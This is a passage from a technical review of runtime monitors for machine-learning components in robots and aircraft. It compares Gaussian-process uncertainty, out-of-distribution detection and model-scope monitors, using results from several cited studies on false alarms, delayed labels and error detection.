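For a residual of 0.10 metres in the robot example, this gives ρ = 0.97. With ρ = 0.9, the rule could accept a prediction so uncertain that this residual would pass as normal. For a residual of 0.05 metres, no threshold is high enough to prevent this, because three standard deviations of the noise alone are 0.06 metres. The calculation still assumes a suitable kernel and length scale.

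### A false alarm rate for a whole movement

A GP monitor can control the chance of a false alarm over a complete movement, rather than at each step, if it combines the GP's own uncertainty with random disturbances to the motion (process noise) and errors in measuring it (measurement noise). From these, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of residuals at least as large as those observed if nothing has changed. Raising an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05 should give a false alarm rate of 5% per movement. Unlike a conformal p-value, this one is correct only if the kernel and noise settings are correct.

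In one simulation from 2026, a GP learned the motion of a pendulum from 10 runs of 14 steps, each step lasting 0.3 seconds. The test then had to detect runs of an altered pendulum, which behaved as if gravity had tilted by 17 degrees. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the test detected 60% of altered runs from their first 10 steps but only about 45% from their first 20.

More data made detection worse because the two pendulums' motion differed noticeably only between steps 8 and 11, and the later steps added mostly noise. If the residuals are independent, the sum of n squared z values has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). A fault that adds 9 to the sum therefore raises it 2.0 standard deviations above normal after 10 steps but only 1.4 after 20.

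The second simulation used an oscillator with 30 training runs of 8 steps, and the test detected 80% of altered runs from 20 steps with a false alarm rate of 5%. The GP's uncertainty was much smaller than the noise, so a better sensor would have helped but more training data would not. For the pendulum, uncertainty and noise contributed about equally. An engineer could compare u with s² before collecting more data to see which improvement is worth paying for.

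These false alarm rates are high for continuous monitoring, since even a 5% chance of a false alarm in each six seconds of motion means one every two minutes on average.

### When the outcome comes too late

The three methods differ in how long a system must wait for a result. The knowledge score needs only the input, so it is available before the machine acts. The residual test in the second stage must wait for the output. The test on the simulated pendulum needs about three seconds of measured motion. The walking-robot monitor compares three seconds of predictions with three seconds of measurements. The newest measurement counts immediately, but the effect of a weak force takes much of that time to build up.

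Even when the outcome arrives quickly, the monitor needs a sensor that can measure it. Marco and colleagues used a motion-tracking system installed in the room, which a robot outdoors would not have. The taxiing aircraft had the same problem because only the simulator supplied its true offset.

In many other applications, the outcome arrives long after the decision. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* notes that a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after a dispute, and that a borrower has defaulted only months after making the loan. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays on monitoring a mental health classifier. When the true outcomes were available immediately, a detector set to respond to a 5% fall in precision did so soon after the classifier began to deteriorate. With a delay of one month,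 or 18 steps, it did not respond during the 20-step simulation, by the end of which only the outcomes of the first few steps could have arrived. A monitor based on PCA reconstruction of the inputs raised no alarm either.

If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to the outcome, the measured error rate is only out of date. It becomes biased when the decision determines which outcomes are observed. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The two-stage rule can create the same gap, because a robot that stops whenever the answer is "unknown" collects no outcomes for unfamiliar inputs, so its GP gets no data on them. One remedy is to obtain the true outcome for a random sample of the refused cases, for instance by letting the robot try them slowly under supervision.

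## 2023 onwards: whether a monitor should look for unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

When outcomes arrive late or never, a monitor has to judge outputs without them. Predictive variance helps only indirectly, because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, and a network can be right on an unfamiliar input or wrong on a familiar one. In a 2023 conference paper, Guérin and colleagues argued that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones.

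"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and calls the task of rejecting all other inputs "out-of-model-scope detection". This avoids the difficulty of defining OOD for a classifier, because a label is either right or wrong, but for a network that estimates distances, someone still has to choose how large an error counts as wrong. Scope also depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same images have different scopes and different ideal monitors.

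### Four cases

Suppose a network processes 10,000 camera images, each clearly either familiar or unfamiliar. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,310 | 490 |
| Unfamiliar image | 80 | 120 |

A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, rejects the 200 unfamiliar images and accepts the rest. It stops 120 of the 610 wrong outputs, or 20%, and lets the other 490 through. The error rate among accepted images is 5.0%, compared with 6.1% without a monitor. Of the 200 images the detector rejects, 80 have correct outputs.

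A better kernel or length scale could not fix this, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. The 490 errors occur on images with many similar training examples, where a GP's variance is low whether or not the network's output is correct.

The result depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. If they made up half of the 10,000 and the error rates stayed at 5% and 60%, the same detector would stop 3,000 of 3,250 wrong outputs, or 92%.

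### A perfect detector on real images

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on three standard image datasets. They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets and two networks, which gave 54 tests. Of the nine sets, three had new classes, three had images that were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels of which images were familiar and which were unfamiliar.

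With new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median test. It never rejected a correct classification, because a network with no label for frogs cannot classify a frog correctly. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct classifications. The brightness test from the background section shows why. If half the images were originals and half had a brightness factor of 2, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch 76% of the errors, but 80% of its alarms would be for correct classifications.

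The 7% figure probably makes OOD detection look more useful than it is, because unfamiliar images are far more common in such tests than in most deployments. If a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images, a perfect detector of new classes stops 93% of all errors when half the images show new classes, but only 13% when one image in a hundred does.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the aim was to detect OOD images or wrong outputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, detected the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. For the other five monitors, they used the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores, which an engineer could not know in advance.

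Their network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The same step would suit a GP, since removing a training input can only raise the variance around it. But removing a misclassified image would have little effect if it were surrounded by correctly classified ones, because these would keep the variance low.

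Other studies tested whether OOD scores can find errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared many scores across several sources of failure, and the network's highest class probability performed best overall. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, report that complex OOD detectors find failures about as well as this score, or worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores were the best at detecting misclassifications in two major types of network. For finding a classifier's errors, its own probabilities are therefore worth trying before adding a GP. The comparison is less relevant to sensors like the aircraft's, because a network that estimates a distance usually has no such probabilities.

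### Criticism from the other side

Guérin and colleagues argue that even a perfect OOD detector would detect the wrong thing. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors, built on classifiers trained only on familiar classes, are also bad at finding OOD inputs. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and others measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

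In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A GP on the same features would also fail, because of the feature collapse described earlier.

Even when the features do differ, only a few of them may be useful for detection. Li and colleagues used PCA to select the most useful feature directions for each OOD dataset, using the OOD images themselves. This improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset could make detection worse on another. GPs have the same problem, because a designer has to fix the kernel's length scales before knowing which features will shift.

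Their criticism of label uncertainty mostly does not apply to GP variance. A photograph of several objects can have several correct labels, so its label uncertainty may be high even though such photographs are common in the training data. Detectors based on label uncertainty separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The entropy of a GP classifier has the same weakness, but the noise-free variance of GP regression is low for an ambiguous image with many similar training examples.

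A classifier trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still miss OOD inputs that resemble its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A GP needs no examples of OOD inputs, which is an advantage when nobody can list the possibilities.

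Li and colleagues agree with Guérin and colleagues about changes that don't alter the right answer, such as noise or a different hospital's scanner. They argue that in many applications, a model that handles such inputs well is more useful than an alarm.

### Why unfamiliarity still matters

Every monitor that acts before the outcome is known relies on a substitute for the error. Guérin and colleagues propose a different way to evaluate monitors, and note that most existing OOD methods can be used unmodified to detect errors.

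Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, aim to detect errors but call OOD detection a "valuable proxy" for doing so. Their monitor, which is not a GP, checks whether the values inside a network fall within the ranges typical of correctly classified images. They set the threshold to accept 90% of correctly classified familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the monitor caught 22% of the errors on familiar images and between 15% and 39% of the errors on various unfamiliar ones. Random alarms on a tenth of the images would have caught 10%. On German traffic signs, an easier dataset, it caught 50% of the errors on familiar images and between 39% and 97% of those on unfamiliar ones. The proxy's usefulness therefore depends on the task, and it can be little better than random alarms.

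The better defence of OOD monitoring is that engineers have little evidence of how a network performs on unfamiliar inputs. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1% on images like those. If it then gives one correct answer in fog, its error rate in fog could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence level. An alarm on that foggy image is a mistake under Guérin's standard, but a regulator could reasonably count it as correct, because nobody had grounds to trust the answer when the aircraft used it.

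*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies this reasoning to a network's internal features. It proposes discarding a position estimate if the features that normally support it are absent, even when the image and the estimate both look normal. It also calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but it tests for the presence of those features rather than the correctness of the estimate.

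### Predicting the failure directly

Another response to the criticism is to predict the harmful event itself. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing the gravity and the pole's length and mass moved the system into states unlike those in training. The controller still kept the pole upright in many of these settings, so an OOD alarm would have stopped a working system.

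Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. It calculates the smallest forecast distance to an obstacle, minus the distance the vehicle must keep, and raises an alarm if the result is less than an allowance for forecasting error. The monitor sets the allowance from recent errors, using a permitted failure rate that changes at each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest checked allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next allowance larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one allowance in ten is too small.

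This guarantee holds for any dataset shift, but only on average over time. With these settings, the allowance is large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of T steps, which is about 80% for T = 200 but only 48% for T = 50. The steps where it is too small can also cluster at sharp corners, where a collision is most likely.

The monitor also collects cases it forecast badly and trains additional forecasting models on them. Lin and colleagues tested it in two simulations. In the first, a small-scale F1Tenth racing car drove through corridors using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. In the second, a race car shared a track with other vehicles. The table compares the full method with a forecast that makes no allowance for error.

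| Unfamiliar condition | Violations predicted, plain | Violations predicted, full | Correct alarms, plain | Correct alarms, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 lidar beams missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
| Heavy lidar noise | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

With missing beams, the adaptive allowance alone raised the share of violations predicted only from 48% to 56%, so most of the gain came from the additional training. That training gave extra weight to runs that ended in a crash, which are easy to collect in a simulator but not on a road. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with an OOD detector, so the results do not show how much better it is than a variance alarm.

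Their monitor assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's position and of every obstacle. In the taxiing study, however, the monitor had to check the position estimate itself, so predicting collisions directly does not replace a check on the sensor.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on labelled examples to predict when a network would miss a person in an image. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the network found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Three OOD methods raised the share only to about 65%. On unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the trained monitor's advantage almost disappeared: the network found on average 34.2% of the people in the images it accepted, compared with 32.8% for an OOD method based on the nearest training examples.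 The trained monitor helped greatly when errors resembled those in its training examples, but neither monitor made the network trustworthy on unfamiliar images.

Similar work continues in robotics, where *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of failure from a robot's planned actions before it carries them out.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned approach. The second, an OOD monitor, rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third, a model-scope monitor, used boxes around the network's internal features, fitted only to correct detections.

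The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of these images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The table gives shares of all 2,212 images.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
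| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The OOD monitor rejected 20% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished between them on these images. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms. Together, the three monitors stopped nearly half the errors but rejected 39% of the right outputs. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

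They then altered the images with fog, blur, noise and brightness, and the OOD monitor became much more effective than the model-scope monitor.

| Alteration | Wrong outputs | Wrong rejected, OOD | Right rejected, OOD | Wrong rejected, model scope | Right rejected, model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
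| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

In heavy noise, the model-scope monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, which is worse than random alarms. This is probably because the noise disturbed the internal features the monitor relies on. The OOD monitor rejected every noisy image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues defend these rejections as a precaution and consider them acceptable because such conditions are rare. They recommend running the OOD monitor first and using the model-scope monitor on the images that remain. This order has a limit with frosted blur, because the OOD monitor let most of those images through.

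They did not test a GP. They classify any monitor that uses a network's internal features as model-scope, even if its designers called it an OOD detector. By that rule, most GPs fitted to neural networks are model-scope monitors. Severe noise could disrupt their inputs too, so an engineer should test them with such noise and consider adding a simple check on the raw image.

### A GP that predicts the error

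A GP trained on a component's errors, like the one Asaadi and colleagues built for the aircraft's camera, lets a monitor look for both unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. When the variance is low and the mean predicts a large error, the monitor can reject an output that an OOD detector would accept because the input is familiar. When the variance is high, the monitor should reject the output as unsupported, even though it may be right.

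In the invented example of 10,000 images, suppose the GP's variance identified all the unfamiliar images and its mean identified 40% of the errors on familiar ones. The monitor would stop 316 of the 610 wrong outputs, or 52%, compared with 20% for the perfect OOD detector. It would also raise some false alarms on familiar images, depending on the limit for the predicted error.

Training the GP on errors can also change which inputs get high variance. With a separate length scale for each feature, as in the robot arm example, the variance responds weakly to features that had little effect on the error in training. This reduces alarms on unfamiliar inputs that don't cause errors, but the monitor may miss a shift that makes one of those features matter, such as a change from noon to night.

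Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest using the corrected score and the variance together to diagnose the cause of a problem. A low corrected score with low variance points to an ordinary mistake, which retraining the classifier might fix. High variance points to an unfamiliar input, which might need filtering out. An engineer should test the mean against known errors on familiar data and, separately, the variance against unfamiliar conditions, because a single combined score could look good even if only one of them works.
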